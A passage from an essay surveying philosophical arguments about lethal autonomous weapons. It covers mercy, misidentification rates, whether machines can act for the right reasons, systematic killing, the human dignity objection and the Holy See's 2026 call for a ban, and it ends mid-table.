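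In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) distinguishes the programmer's "macro-choice" to have a weapon attack enemy combatants from the machine's "micro-choice" of one combatant over two others. Nobody may ever learn why the machine attacked that one. He doesn't think the micro-choice wrongs the victim, because soldiers often die just from being in the wrong place. He is more concerned that nobody can revise the decision to kill once the weapon is on its way. Even a bomber pilot at 15,000 feet has to decide whether to press the button, and soldiers under orders have often held their fire, some out of pity or mercy.

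Leveringhaus concludes that losing this last chance needs a strong justification but does not make autonomous weapons wrong in every case, because an enemy combatant has no right to mercy. This seems about right. A soldier who finds an enemy washing in a stream and lets him go has done something good that no one could have demanded. An army that removes every opportunity for such acts has lost something, although it has not violated anyone's rights.

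### Mistakes as a rate

An army can estimate how often a targeting rule will fail before anyone has died from it. In an invented example, a town has 50,000 inhabitants, of whom 500 are fighters, and an army's software flags 95 per cent of fighters and 1 per cent of civilians. The software would flag 475 fighters and 495 of the 49,500 civilians, so just over half of the 970 people flagged would be civilians.

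This happens because civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1, so even a small fraction of them is a large number. If the army used the same software at a camp with 500 fighters and 500 civilians, it would flag 475 fighters and five civilians, so only about 1 per cent of those flagged would be civilians. The army could therefore test the software at the camp, find it excellent, and take it to the town, where a weapon that attacked everyone flagged would kill more civilians than fighters. Engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent to bring the civilian share of those flagged in the town down to a tenth.

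A soldier who shoots a civilian by mistake may have honestly and reasonably believed that the man was a fighter. A commander who lets a weapon attack everyone the software flags cannot believe the same of all 970 people, because he can know beforehand that about half are civilians, even though he doesn't know which ones. The law requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and here each flagged person is slightly more likely than not to be one. These deaths also differ from the incidental harm that proportionality sometimes permits, because the weapon would attack the 495 civilians as targets rather than hit them while attacking someone else.

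Better software would reduce mistakes, but someone would still have to decide how many to accept. Suppose the engineers offer a stricter setting that flags 60 per cent of fighters and 0.1 per cent of civilians. In the town, it would flag 300 fighters and about 50 civilians, or about 175 fewer fighters and 445 fewer civilians than the first setting. Whoever picks the setting decides how many civilian lives to risk for each additional fighter. A soldier at a checkpoint seldom has to make that decision, but the general who writes his rules of engagement does, because he knows that some soldiers will shoot the wrong people.

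Human soldiers also make mistakes, but their mistakes are less alike. If a piece of software mistakes a farmer with a hoe for a man with a rifle, every copy will repeat the mistake until somebody notices and corrects it. Soldiers have different backgrounds, and one who grew up on a farm may recognize the hoe.

If a hundred soldiers each meet a farmer and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of shooting him, about five farmers will die. If a hundred machines running the same software take the soldiers' place, and there is a 5 per cent chance of a fault that makes every machine shoot, then probably no farmer will die, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all hundred will. The average is five deaths in both cases, so an army that compares only averages will overlook the risk of a massacre. Real soldiers' errors are not fully independent, however, because soldiers share prejudices and rumours.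 Engineers can also correct a software fault in every copy at once.

### Whether killing requires the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that killing by a machine would be morally objectionable even if the machine attacked only lawful targets. Their case has two parts.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can reduce moral judgement to rules for it to follow.
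2. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. Those who kill in war must do so for the right reasons.
5. A machine cannot act for reasons at all, because it has no beliefs or similar attitudes.
6. Therefore there is always a moral reason against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions, although other reasons may outweigh it.

Philosophers have long claimed that moral judgement does not reduce to rules. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a critical discussion of the paper, quotes John McDowell's remark that with any moral code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The tank that tows an ambulance is such a case.

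The first premise was doubtful even in 2015, and learning systems have since made it harder to defend. Engineers who train software on examples do not have to state the rules it ends up following. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* pointed out that a machine might infer moral principles this way from a large set of sample cases. Large language models can now discuss whether a proposed strike is proportionate, although nobody wrote rules for their answers. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them, but this argument is also less convincing for software that has learned from examples.

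That does not show that such systems make moral judgements. A system trained on human verdicts may only predict what people would say, and its predictions are least reliable in unusual cases, where McDowell expected rules to fail. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* uses "moral judgement" only for judgements about what is right or good in a sense that does not reduce to anything else, and a prediction about people's verdicts is not obviously such a judgement. The question also has little bearing on existing weapons, since software that learned to recognise lorries from photographs does not assess whether anyone should destroy them.

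Perhaps the weapon doesn't need moral judgement. The philosopher Susanne Burri, quoted in *A case for "killer robots"*, replies that it is enough for a conscientious commander to deploy the weapon only where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. In the open desert, "this is an enemy tank" may be such a condition. Her reply works as long as the commander can foresee what the weapon will encounter, so it applies much better to a short search of empty ground than to a long search of a town.

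The second part of the argument concerns reasons. A soldier might join the army because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, then shoot an armed enemy in battle when any other soldier would have fired. Most people would find him disturbing, and Purves and his colleagues take such reactions to show that motives matter to whether a killing is right.

A soldier who kills out of hatred, however, disturbs us partly because he is likely to shoot a prisoner when nobody is watching. If we stipulate that he will never break a rule, we may still think badly of him, but it is much less clear that he should have held his fire. The man he killed was a lawful target whatever the soldier's motive. The example thus supports a judgement about the soldier's character more than about the killing, and that judgement does not apply to a machine because a machine has no character.

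Purves and his colleagues offer a better comparison, the sociopath, who like the machine is not moved by moral reasons. They think it is regrettable when a few sociopaths get into an army, and that it would be much worse if a state chose to fight its wars with them. That also seems right, but again partly because sociopaths are dangerous. We could remove the danger by imagining sociopaths who reliably spare civilians. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* describes a similar case, in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine with none does so 5 per cent of the time. Few people in the line of fire would prefer the soldier. Purves and his colleagues can accept this, since they hold that saving lives may outweigh their objection.

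Their view has an odder consequence for landmines. An ordinary mine does not select its victims, so it does not select them for the wrong reasons. If engineers added a sensor that kept the mine from harming children, the improved mine would, according to Purves and his colleagues, face a serious objection that the ordinary one does not. They add that the sensor might still be worth adding overall. But it is hard to see why it should count against the mine at all, which suggests that the requirement to act for the right reasons applies to the people who lay mines, not the mines themselves.

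### The weapon as a tool

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) presents a dilemma for those who hold that the machine itself is morally significant. If the weapon is not a moral agent, whatever it does results from decisions by the people who designed and launched it, or from a genuine accident. If it is a moral agent, it is responsible for what it does and may also have rights, so sending it to war or switching it off could wrong it. In his longer paper, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he argues that Purves and his colleagues rely on the incoherent idea that a weapon can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them.

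Robillard argues that it makes no moral difference whether a set of decision procedures runs on a computer or in a building full of workers, and that we should assess both as we would any other social institution. Suppose a hundred clerks compared photographs with a checklist and telephoned the matches to a gun crew. If the gun killed the wrong person, we would ask who wrote the checklist, who approved it and who ordered the gun crew to act on it, rather than say that the building had decided to kill him.

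The comparison with artillery strengthens this view. A gunner who shells a map square does not choose which individuals die there, and a shell may kill one man and spare his neighbour for no reason anyone could give. If this is acceptable against lawful targets, it is hard to see why it would be unacceptable when software rather than the wind determines which soldier dies. Leveringhaus draws the same parallel with a mortar. Jenkins and Purves themselves, replying to another critic in *Robots and Respect* (2016), called the moral distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones illusory.

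The tool view is right that people make the decision and that killing without choosing individuals is nothing new, but it doesn't address how much those people knew about what they were deciding. A commander who orders shelling knows which square the shells will hit and when. An observer can tell her who is there, and she can delay the order if a column of refugees enters the square. A commander who launches a searching weapon has approved a kind of target and may not know where the weapon will find one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in 2018 that it is not enough for people to have developed, deployed and activated a weapon, and that the intent of the person who activates it must also be closely enough connected to the consequences of the specific attack.

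An office differs somewhat from software because a clerk who sees an ambulance behind the tank in the photograph can tell a supervisor. Most clerks might not bother, but software that has no category for the situation cannot raise the problem at all. So it can matter morally whether people or computers carry out a procedure, even if neither the office nor the computer is an agent. Who deserves blame when the procedure kills the wrong person is a separate question.

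### Systematic killing

Defenders of autonomous weapons often point out that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage or fear, which machines do not feel. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reply that many of the worst atrocities were cold and orderly. They call such killing "intensified systematization", in which classifying people and optimising their elimination become the main priorities.

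Renic and Schwarz's examples of systematic violence include the Second Boer War, in which the British measured success by a weekly "bag" of guerrillas killed, wounded or captured, and cleared women and children from the countryside. In Vietnam, the American command counted bodies to measure progress, and soldiers came to treat anyone in a conical hat or loose dark clothes as a potential enemy. They also discuss the camps of Nazi Germany, but deny that genocide and autonomous weapons are morally equivalent. They describe systematic violence as a spectrum from the routine and unproblematic to the genocidal.

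They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people take part in such killing. In 1973, Kelman described three processes. When an authority approves the violence, people feel less need to judge it themselves. When the violence becomes routine, they focus on the details of their task and have fewer occasions to ask what it is for. And when they come to see the victims as less than human, they no longer apply ordinary moral rules to them.

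Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three. Operators tend to defer to a system that seems more competent than they are, so the machine becomes a kind of authority. Armies divide the work among programmers, commanders and operators, none of whom has to face the whole of it. The targeting software represents a person as a pattern of data with a confidence score, which may have little to do with what that person has done. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) adds the risk of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who no longer make moral judgements lose the ability to make them well.

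People did the killing in all of these examples, though. The soldiers in Vietnam looked at the farmers they shot. The American drone programme also had human crews, and Barack Obama said "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". The history therefore shows that broad categories and quotas are dangerous, and that a human at the trigger often fails to prevent the harm. It does not show that autonomy would make matters worse, and the evidence includes no measured comparison between units that use such weapons and units that don't.

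The argument also fits some weapons much better than others. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military system does not always transfer to another. Software that scores a town's residents as probable fighters might well lead people to regard the enemy as vermin, even if an officer approves every name, but a Phalanx that fires at an incoming missile does not.

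Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who thinks autonomous weapons merely execute rules that people have programmed, answered Renic and Schwarz in a 2025 symposium. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he asks whether his critics reject any comparison between human and machine conduct or simply doubt that machines would ever do better. Renic and Schwarz concede that human soldiers constantly fall short of the standards the two scholars defend, but object that autonomous weapons lack even the capacity to meet them. Someone who lives in the target area may reasonably care more about how a soldier or weapon performs in practice than about whether it has that capacity.

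A narrower version of their argument survives these replies. When a government gives its army a bad rule, some soldiers apply it half-heartedly, look away or refuse. An autonomous weapon applies the rule to everyone who fits it. MacIntosh values this same uniformity because it prevents angry soldiers from departing from a good rule. Delegation thus makes the outcome depend more on the rule and whoever writes it. Careful lawyers and honest reporting would make that dependence reassuring, but it would be alarming in an army whose commanders want a high body count.

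### Where the change is gradual and where it is sharp

Existing weapons differ in several ways, and for most of these the moral change is gradual. A commander knows less about what the weapon will attack as it searches for longer and over a wider area, and as the target profile becomes less predictable. As fighters become rarer among the people nearby, the share of civilians among those the software flags rises steadily, from about 1 per cent at the camp to 51 per cent in the town. The time somebody has to call off an attack may also shrink from an hour to a few seconds and then to nothing.

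The moral change is sharp at the point where people stop choosing specific targets, because then nobody has judged that this particular target may be attacked and only a rule covers it. Beyond that point the change is gradual again, since "any tank on this road" leaves the machine less to decide than "any tank in this district". Some weapons are hard to place on either side, such as a drone that waits for its lorry to come out from behind a barn.

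The moral difference between targeting objects and targeting people is nearly as large, because a person can stop being a lawful target in a moment, which a tank rarely does. The ICRC found that ethical concerns were most acute for weapons that target people directly, and suggested that the ethical boundary might currently lie between those weapons and ones that target objects. But a weapon aimed only at vehicles still raises these concerns, because a tank usually has a crew.

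## Dignity as a boundary

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to one that never hit a civilian. They hold that letting a machine select and kill a human being violates that person's dignity, the worth everyone has as a person, which limits what others may do to them whatever the benefit. If they are right, better software alone will not remove the objection. Their position is hardest to defend when the target is an enemy soldier. The law already allows people to kill enemy soldiers in many ugly ways, so opponents have to explain what is wrong with letting a machine select and kill them.

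### Three senses of dignity

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant held that things have a price but persons have dignity, a worth that nobody can lose. He concluded that we must never treat a person merely as a means. An officer who forces captured villagers to walk across a minefield to clear it treats them that way. It is less clear that a rifleman who shoots an enemy soldier does so, since he isn't using the soldier for anything and would have preferred that the soldier not be there.

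People also use "dignity" for a standard of treatment, as when they call prison conditions undignified. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2019) reports the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher's short list of the basic rights this standard involves, which includes rights against severe humiliation, to a minimum of freedom, and to relief from suffering. Distinguishing this standard from a person's worth solves a puzzle that Sharkey takes from the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt. We say that concentration camp guards robbed prisoners of their dignity, and also that nobody could take it from them. The prisoners kept their worth, but the guards treated them far below the standard it requires.

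In a third sense, dignity concerns what an act expresses about its victim. Someone who spits on a corpse causes no pain but expresses contempt for the dead person.

Arguments against autonomous weapons draw on all three senses, often without saying which. The five below are easier to assess one at a time.

### The victim as data

Christof Heyns, who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to "an object that has to be destroyed". The political scientists Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), write that the victim becomes a data point. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots calls this "digital dehumanisation". The argument needs dignity as a worth that objects lack:

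1. It is wrong to treat a person as an object.
2. A weapon that attacks people by target profile responds only to sensor data that match the profile.
3. To kill someone on the strength of such a match alone is to treat him as an object.
4. Therefore it is wrong to attack people by target profile.

The philosopher Zając (2020) rejects the third premise in *No Right To Mercy*. He argues that soldiers in combat already treat each other as threats and ignore nearly everything else about each other, and that the law of war permits this as long as the enemy is a lawful target. A machine-gunner who sees grey uniforms 300 metres away responds to a colour and an outline. Zając adds that a machine has no life to protect, so it could take more risks to capture people instead of killing them.

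A better answer looks at what the profile contains, since the gunner's ability to notice more than the uniform is a point about accuracy or mercy. Soldiers wear uniforms partly so that others can tell them from civilians. A man's age, sex and phone contacts don't serve that purpose, and a score based on them may fit a taxi driver as well as a militia courier. Killing him because of that score treats him as an instance of a type he never joined. The argument is therefore strong against statistical profiles of people but weak against uniforms. It also applies when an officer approves the strike, if the officer looks only at the score.

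### Grasping what a life is

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that whoever takes a life must understand its value and what its loss means, which an inanimate machine cannot do. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who represents the Holy See in Geneva, makes a related distinction. A machine can make a choice, but a decision is a human act in which someone weighs ethical considerations such as dignity, as The Catholic Herald (2025) reports. This argument also starts from dignity as worth:

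1. A decision to kill respects the worth of a human life only if whoever makes it grasps what a human life is.
2. No machine grasps this.
3. Therefore letting a machine decide to kill a person fails to respect that worth.

Zając objects that hardly any soldier in history has met Docherty's standard. Most soldiers who fought well in good causes did not contemplate the value of each life before firing, and nobody could have checked whether they did. In his view, an enemy's rights concern how others treat him, not what they think of him. Zając holds that the people who write the rules need to appreciate the value of life, but the people bound by those rules need only obey them.

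Docherty's supporters can reply that a soldier must have the capacity to understand, even if he seldom uses it. A tired gunner who fires without thinking still has that capacity. This answers Zając's objection to the first premise, but the argument then faces another. If the weapon is only a tool, as Robillard maintains, then the commander makes the decision, and she knows what a human life is. The argument therefore gives no grounds for condemning the weapon's use unless it also requires her to be aware of the particular person she is about to kill.

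The philosopher Peter Asaro, a leader of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, holds that people deserve a valid reason before they lose their lives, and that a software calculation is not the human review they are owed. The lawyer Saxon (2016) replies in his Leiden doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, that the law of war has never required soldiers to give their enemies reasons. Civilians who die in a proportionate attack are also unlikely to know why it happened. He thinks what matters is how and why we are treated, not by whom or by what.

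Asaro need not claim that anyone must tell the victim the reason for killing him, only that there must be one that concerns him. But even that is a demanding standard in war. An army shells a trench because enemy soldiers hold it, and that reason applies to everyone there, including a cook who arrived that morning and whom no one on the other side has seen.

Some critics also call machine killings arbitrary. Zając answers that a process could not be arbitrary if it reliably reached the same verdicts as experts in the law of war, because it would have to respond to the factors that matter under that law. This is right if "arbitrary" means unconnected with good reasons. If critics mean that no person considered this victim, they are repeating the demand for awareness.

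### Appeal and mercy

A person facing a human attacker can plead with him, or may simply be lucky enough to meet a man who has seen too much killing. This argument treats dignity as a standard of treatment:

1. However lawful it is to kill an enemy, he should keep some chance that his attacker will relent.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot feel pity, and nobody can plead with it.
3. If no person can call it off either, its target has no such chance.
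4. Therefore attacking someone with such a weapon treats him below the standard he is owed.

Zając finds this the only dignity argument that is valid and does not reduce to another kind of argument. He still thinks it is far too weak to justify a ban, because mercy toward an enemy can harm other people. When the Confederate army was abandoning Richmond in 1865, General Ulysses S. Grant saw its soldiers escaping across a bridge and did not bring up his artillery. He explained that he had no heart to fire on beaten men and hoped to capture them soon. Over the following week they fought his troops in some of the most desperate combat of the war. Grant knew the wider situation and had the authority to take that risk. A private who spares an enemy usually has neither that knowledge nor that authority, so Zając suspects that mercy by ordinary soldiers does more harm than good on average.

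Zając's estimate depends on the merciful soldier fighting for the just side. He is right that soldiers on the unjust side should not fight at all, but they do. When an invading soldier takes pity on a defender, the just side loses nothing and one of its members survives. Any rule about autonomous weapons will apply to invaders as well as defenders, so a fair estimate has to include mercy on both sides.

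The first premise is still doubtful because, as Leveringhaus pointed out, an enemy combatant has no right to mercy. But someone with no right to a favour can still have a complaint when others make the favour impossible. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in 2013, when it held that a life sentence must leave some prospect of release, even though a particular prisoner may never earn it. Soldiers already have a comparable prospect of being spared because they can surrender, provided the weapon recognises surrender. A soldier who is asleep, or whose own officers would shoot him for raising his hands, does not have that prospect.

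Children are the most troubling case. Zając recounts an episode from the military writer Paul Scharre, whose small unit was watching a Taliban-held village when a child of about six came out to act as a spotter. The soldiers would not consider shooting the child, although sparing the child risked the mission and an attack by a much larger force. Zając answers that armies could order their weapons to spare anyone below a certain height, and that nearby soldiers could take back control in a case like this. Such orders would help, but only in situations that somebody has foreseen, and part of the value of mercy is that soldiers can show it in situations nobody foresaw.

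### The duty to think

Saxon rejects the claim that a lawful killing by machine violates the dignity of the person who dies. He argues instead that delegation violates the dignity of the living. Heyns had a similar worry about the people in whose name a machine kills, who lose the opportunity to make a moral decision. Saxon's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human dignity includes the exercise of reason and judgement about grave matters.
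2. Few matters are graver than whether to kill someone.
3. People who leave such decisions to machines stop exercising their judgement about them, and over time become less able to.
4. Therefore leaving those decisions to machines violates the dignity of the people who give them up.

Saxon is especially concerned about speed. If machines fight faster than anyone can follow, people cannot notice bad reasoning as it happens or stop it. They could study the electronic records later, but he thinks the meaning of the decision is lost by then. He does not object to all automation. An autopilot holding an altitude follows a mechanical rule that needs little thought, whereas a decision to kill often involves conflicting principles.

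An obvious objection is that people give up decisions all the time without losing their dignity. A patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut, and a general leaves most of the killing to others. Some soldiers would be glad to give up decisions about killing, and Saxon himself observes that autonomous weapons could spare them terrible memories of choices with only bad options. The argument also seems to leave out the person who died if the chief wrong in a killing is done to the killers.

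Saxon can reply that the patient and the general hand their decisions to other people, who go on thinking about them. He also regards judgement about killing as a responsibility as well as a privilege, so soldiers cannot waive it because it is painful, and he accepts that enforcing it may amount to "principled paternalism". This is a respectable position, but its third premise is a psychological prediction, and he offers little direct evidence for it. The premise also concerns habits more than single attacks. A commander who plans carefully for a week before using an autonomous weapon once has probably thought harder about killing than someone who approves forty strikes in a morning.

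### What the killing expresses

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that using autonomous weapons profoundly disrespects the enemy's humanity. Zając reports that Sparrow follows Thomas Nagel in holding that respect requires some interpersonal relationship even with the people one attacks. In an early draft, Sparrow compared killing by robot to the treatment of vermin.

The philosopher Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, illustrates the comparison with a university that buys a derelict building full of rodents carrying a lethal disease. Most people would have no objection to sending in an autonomous robot to exterminate them. Many would balk if the robot's targets were human, even if it were as accurate as a person. The objection is most plausible when it rests on shared meaning rather than on what the attacker privately feels:

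1. An act can wrong someone by expressing that he is worth little, even if it does him no further harm.
2. What an act expresses depends on what people generally take it to mean.
3. People generally take killing by machine to mean that the victims are worth no more than vermin.
4. Therefore killing people by machine wrongs them.

International criminal law supports the first two premises. The International Criminal Court's rules count the dead among possible victims of "outrages upon personal dignity" and take account of the victim's cultural background. Saxon mentions a case in which judges held that burying corpses in latrine pits was such an outrage. The corpses felt nothing, so the wrong must lie in what the burial expressed. But the law does not support the conclusion. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2001 that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity. Saxon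 also notes that, under the case law, an outrage depends on what was done to the victim, not on whether a person or a machine did it.

Zając disputes the comparison with vermin. Nobody offers rats a chance to surrender, gives them medical treatment or negotiates peace with them, but an army whose weapons obeyed the law of war would do all this for its enemies. He adds that in almost all forms of modern combat, soldiers have no interpersonal relationship with their targets.

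The third premise is the weakest. Rosert and Sauer cite surveys in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed such weapons (2013) and 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI (2018). But people may oppose a weapon because they fear it will go wrong, without thinking that it insults its victims. Sparrow's defenders can fairly reply that an insult that depends on convention, such as an obscene gesture, is still an insult. Conventions change, though, and if armies used these weapons for twenty years, people might come to see them much as they see artillery. The wrong that this argument describes would then disappear without any change in the weapons.

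### A property that only autonomous weapons have

Kahn says opponents of autonomous weapons need to find a property that all these weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with human dignity. He thinks they have struggled to agree on one.

If dignity is to separate autonomous weapons from everything else, all autonomous weapons must violate it. A Phalanx that shoots down a missile over open sea does not, because it kills nobody. Restricting the claim to weapons that select people easily fixes this, but it is harder to show that only those weapons violate dignity.

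A landmine reduces its victim to a weight, understands nothing, and cannot respond to an appeal. It fails every condition that the dignity arguments impose, except perhaps the one about contempt, since people don't take a mine to express any. Mines count as autonomous weapons on the standard view, so they don't strictly refute these arguments, but they do show that any violation began long before software could recognise a face. The campaign against anti-personnel mines succeeded on other grounds. According to Rosert and Sauer, its central charge was that mines cannot distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Anyone who thinks mines violate dignity as such has to accept that a mine in a fenced field where only enemy soldiers go violates it too.

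High-altitude bombing involves a person from start to finish. Saxon quotes the journalist Frances FitzGerald on Vietnamese villagers for whom bombs fell from "an invisible pilot with incomprehensible intentions". The crew could not see the individuals below, who could not plead with them. So bombing also has two of the candidate properties: nobody is aware of the particular victim, and the victim cannot appeal to anyone. But the crew had chosen the place and the moment, and they could still turn back before releasing the bombs.

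People further down the chain may not have even that much choice. Suppose a mortar crew receives coordinates by radio at night. The soldiers don't know whether they are firing at a trench, a crossroads or a barn, and nobody is watching where the shells land. The officer who sent the coordinates picked them because enemy troops sometimes pass that way. Nobody knows who will die or can show them mercy, even though no machine selected the target.

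After these comparisons, the only remaining candidate for what violates dignity is that a machine matched a person to a profile and attacked him without a human decision about him. Unlike bombers and mortars, autonomous weapons that target people have this property, but they have it by definition. Saying that it violates dignity only restates the conclusion that the arguments were supposed to explain.

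Two identical deaths illustrate the difficulty. Two soldiers lie in the same trench. A drone's missile kills one after its pilot picks him out on a screen. A second later, an identical missile from an identical drone in autonomous mode kills the other. Neither man hears anything first, and no one who examines the bodies could tell which drone killed which man. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, by the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker, predicts that such cases will be common because armed forces will generally prefer drones that can switch between the two modes. Observers would then have to say that someone's dignity may have been violated, but that they do not know whether it was.

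Baker admits that a hidden violation is still a violation, as when a voyeur is never caught. Similarly, if a judge convicts one guilty prisoner after a fair trial and secretly convicts another by tossing a coin, the judge has plainly wronged the second, even though both are guilty and serve the same sentence in the same cell block. The soldiers' identical deaths therefore do not prove that the two killings are morally equivalent. They show only that any moral difference cannot lie in what the soldiers experienced, which rules out explanations based on pain or felt humiliation.

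The comparison with the prisoners also shows that the dignity argument lacks a reason to think soldiers are owed individual consideration. The judge wronged the second prisoner because every defendant is entitled to a hearing, but a soldier in wartime has no such right, and the enemy may shell his trench without considering him at all. Until someone supplies that reason, it is hard to see what the second soldier in the trench lost that the first one had.

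Kahn's test is too strict in one way, because an objection to a weapon can be sound even if it also applies to other weapons. Poison gas would be no more acceptable if some other weapon caused the same agony. Opponents of autonomous weapons could therefore accept that blind shelling also violates dignity, and Sharkey does accept that autonomous weapons are not unique in this respect. But most of these opponents are not pacifists, and the further they extend the objection, the more of ordinary warfare they condemn.

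Kahn's own proposal avoids this problem by defining dignity less demandingly. An act in a just war meets his basic standard if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes civilians from combatants, does not target civilians, and minimises incidental harm to them. A machine that behaved as a responsible soldier would could meet it, though he thought in 2022 that machines would match well-trained soldiers in few, if any, contexts. His standard is clear and usable, but it is so close to the existing law of war that "dignity" adds hardly anything.

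### How much weight the concept can bear

According to Zając, Birnbacher thinks writers throughout the debate inflate the concept of dignity in three ways: they apply it to humanity as a whole instead of to individuals, they count every immoral act as a violation of it, and they use the word to end discussion. Calling an act contrary to dignity then only repeats that the act is wrong, without explaining why.

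Birnbacher does accept a more concrete argument that autonomous weapons could violate the dignity of civilians. People who live under unpredictable weapons that only the enemy owns, and that may mistake them for fighters, could suffer fear severe enough to deny them a minimally decent life. This fear fits the idea of dignity as a standard of treatment, and researchers could investigate it by interviewing the people affected. But piloted drones can cause the same fear. Birnbacher also excludes soldiers from the argument, reasoning that they are active participants in war. Zając rightly objects that soldiers can still be wronged, since the law forbids killing them by treachery or with needless suffering.

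Ariadna Pop, writing for the Red Cross in 2018, made a similar complaint about unexplained claims. In Sharkey's summary, Pop argues that any use of force interferes with a person's ability to choose, so an appeal to Kantian autonomy gives no reason to object to machines in particular. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers another conception of dignity, as a high rank that modern societies extend to everyone. Someone might argue on this basis that death at the hands of a lesser being is beneath a human, as a nobleman might resent being struck by a servant. Pop noted that opponents of autonomous weapons don't make this argument, which would probably make their complaint sound like wounded pride.

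In *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, the defence researcher Adam Saxton (2016), not to be confused with Saxon, thinks war damages dignity whatever weapons people use. He asks whether infantrymen mown down in the First World War died with substantially more dignity than the victims of a future autonomous gun would. His question works well against claims about dying with dignity, but less well against Saxon's argument, which concerns the people who survive. Saxon thinks the main threat to dignity is a changing relationship between soldiers and their weapons, which could weaken soldiers' sense of responsibility.

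Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons but advises other opponents not to rest their case on dignity alone. People disagree about what the word means, and many other things violate dignity under one definition or another. Her example is KAIST, a South Korean university facing a boycott, whose president promised to do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The promise sounded good, but it was unclear what other research it excluded. Sharkey prefers to argue that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionality.

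Rosert and Sauer instead emphasize dignity over inaccuracy. They warn that an argument based on inaccuracy may no longer hold once the technology improves, and that it implies killing soldiers by machine is acceptable as long as civilians are safe. It could also lead states to accept autonomous weapons in marked zones or on the high seas instead of banning them. But if dignity requires a human decision, no technical advance can meet that requirement. They answer the objection that dignity is vague by pointing out that lawyers use "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" every day, though these terms are also vague.

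The reply about vagueness is only half convincing. People disagree about borderline civilians, but everyone knows that a toddler is a civilian. With dignity, people disagree about the central case, which is whether killing someone with an autonomous weapon violates their dignity.

The five arguments also differ in how well they would withstand technical progress. The argument about grasping what a life is would fail against a machine that could grasp it, however remote that prospect. A weapon that examined each person closely, and held its fire when something about them did not fit, would weaken the complaint about data. Engineers could even build in a capacity to spare lawful targets, though critics might deny that this was mercy. Saxon's argument is the safest of the five, because better machines would tempt people to think even less. The argument from disrespect also survives any improvement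 in the weapons, but it depends on public attitudes, which may shift.

A claim that evidence can't refute is useful in a campaign, but it may still be false. Rosert and Sauer's article offers little to persuade someone who doesn't already feel that death by algorithm is an affront. Sharkey's advice therefore seems wiser, though the two sides differ little in practice, since Rosert and Sauer are willing to use any valid argument against these weapons.

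### The Holy See

The Catholic Church has pressed the dignity argument on governments more insistently than almost anyone else. In February 2026 the Holy See told the Conference on Disarmament, a UN body separate from the CCW, that the world had reached "a critical juncture", according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). In October Pope Leo XIV urged states to ban lethal autonomous weapons and said that certain decisions must never be delegated to AI, according to El Diario de Sonora's *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales* (2026).

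The Holy See then submitted a position paper, dated 19 November 2026, to the CCW's review conference. Payne, in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, quotes its central claim that machines "can make only calculations", whereas moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as people. The Holy See also objects that AI has made war more impersonal by "reducing victims to data".

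RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, a Spanish-language account from a Catholic network, explains that the Holy See regards obeying the law of war as necessary but not sufficient, because it does not settle whether delegating lethal force is legitimate in the first place. Conduct that no treaty forbids may still offend the public conscience, to which the law of war itself appeals in the Martens clause. The paper calls for a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons and for a binding agreement that would include a ban on systems that target people.

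The Holy See combines the complaint about data with the claim that only a being with a conscience may decide to kill. Both face the difficulties already described. Zając would deny that any prior question exists, because he thinks the law of war already expresses full respect for the value of life. The paper's most useful part is a practical demand that people can accept without sharing its view of machines. Commanders must have a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse to use force, and where the pace of operations rules this out, nominal supervision does not count as control.

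### Where each argument puts the boundary

People who agree that dignity sets a boundary can disagree about which weapons cross it. The table shows how three of the arguments apply to six attacks.

| Attack | No one may die on the strength of a profile alone | Someone must be aware of the particular target | Someone must be able to relent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Reaper crew watch a man laying a mine and fire at him | Passes | Passes | Passes until the last seconds |
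| An officer approves a name because its score is high, and a crew bombs the address | Fails | Passes | Passes until the bomb falls |
| A drone with target lock loses its link on the way to a lorry whose driver the operator has seen | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| A mortar crew shells a crossroads at night with nobody watching | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A Harpy dives at a radar, and nobody knew its crew was there | Passes | Fails | Fails |
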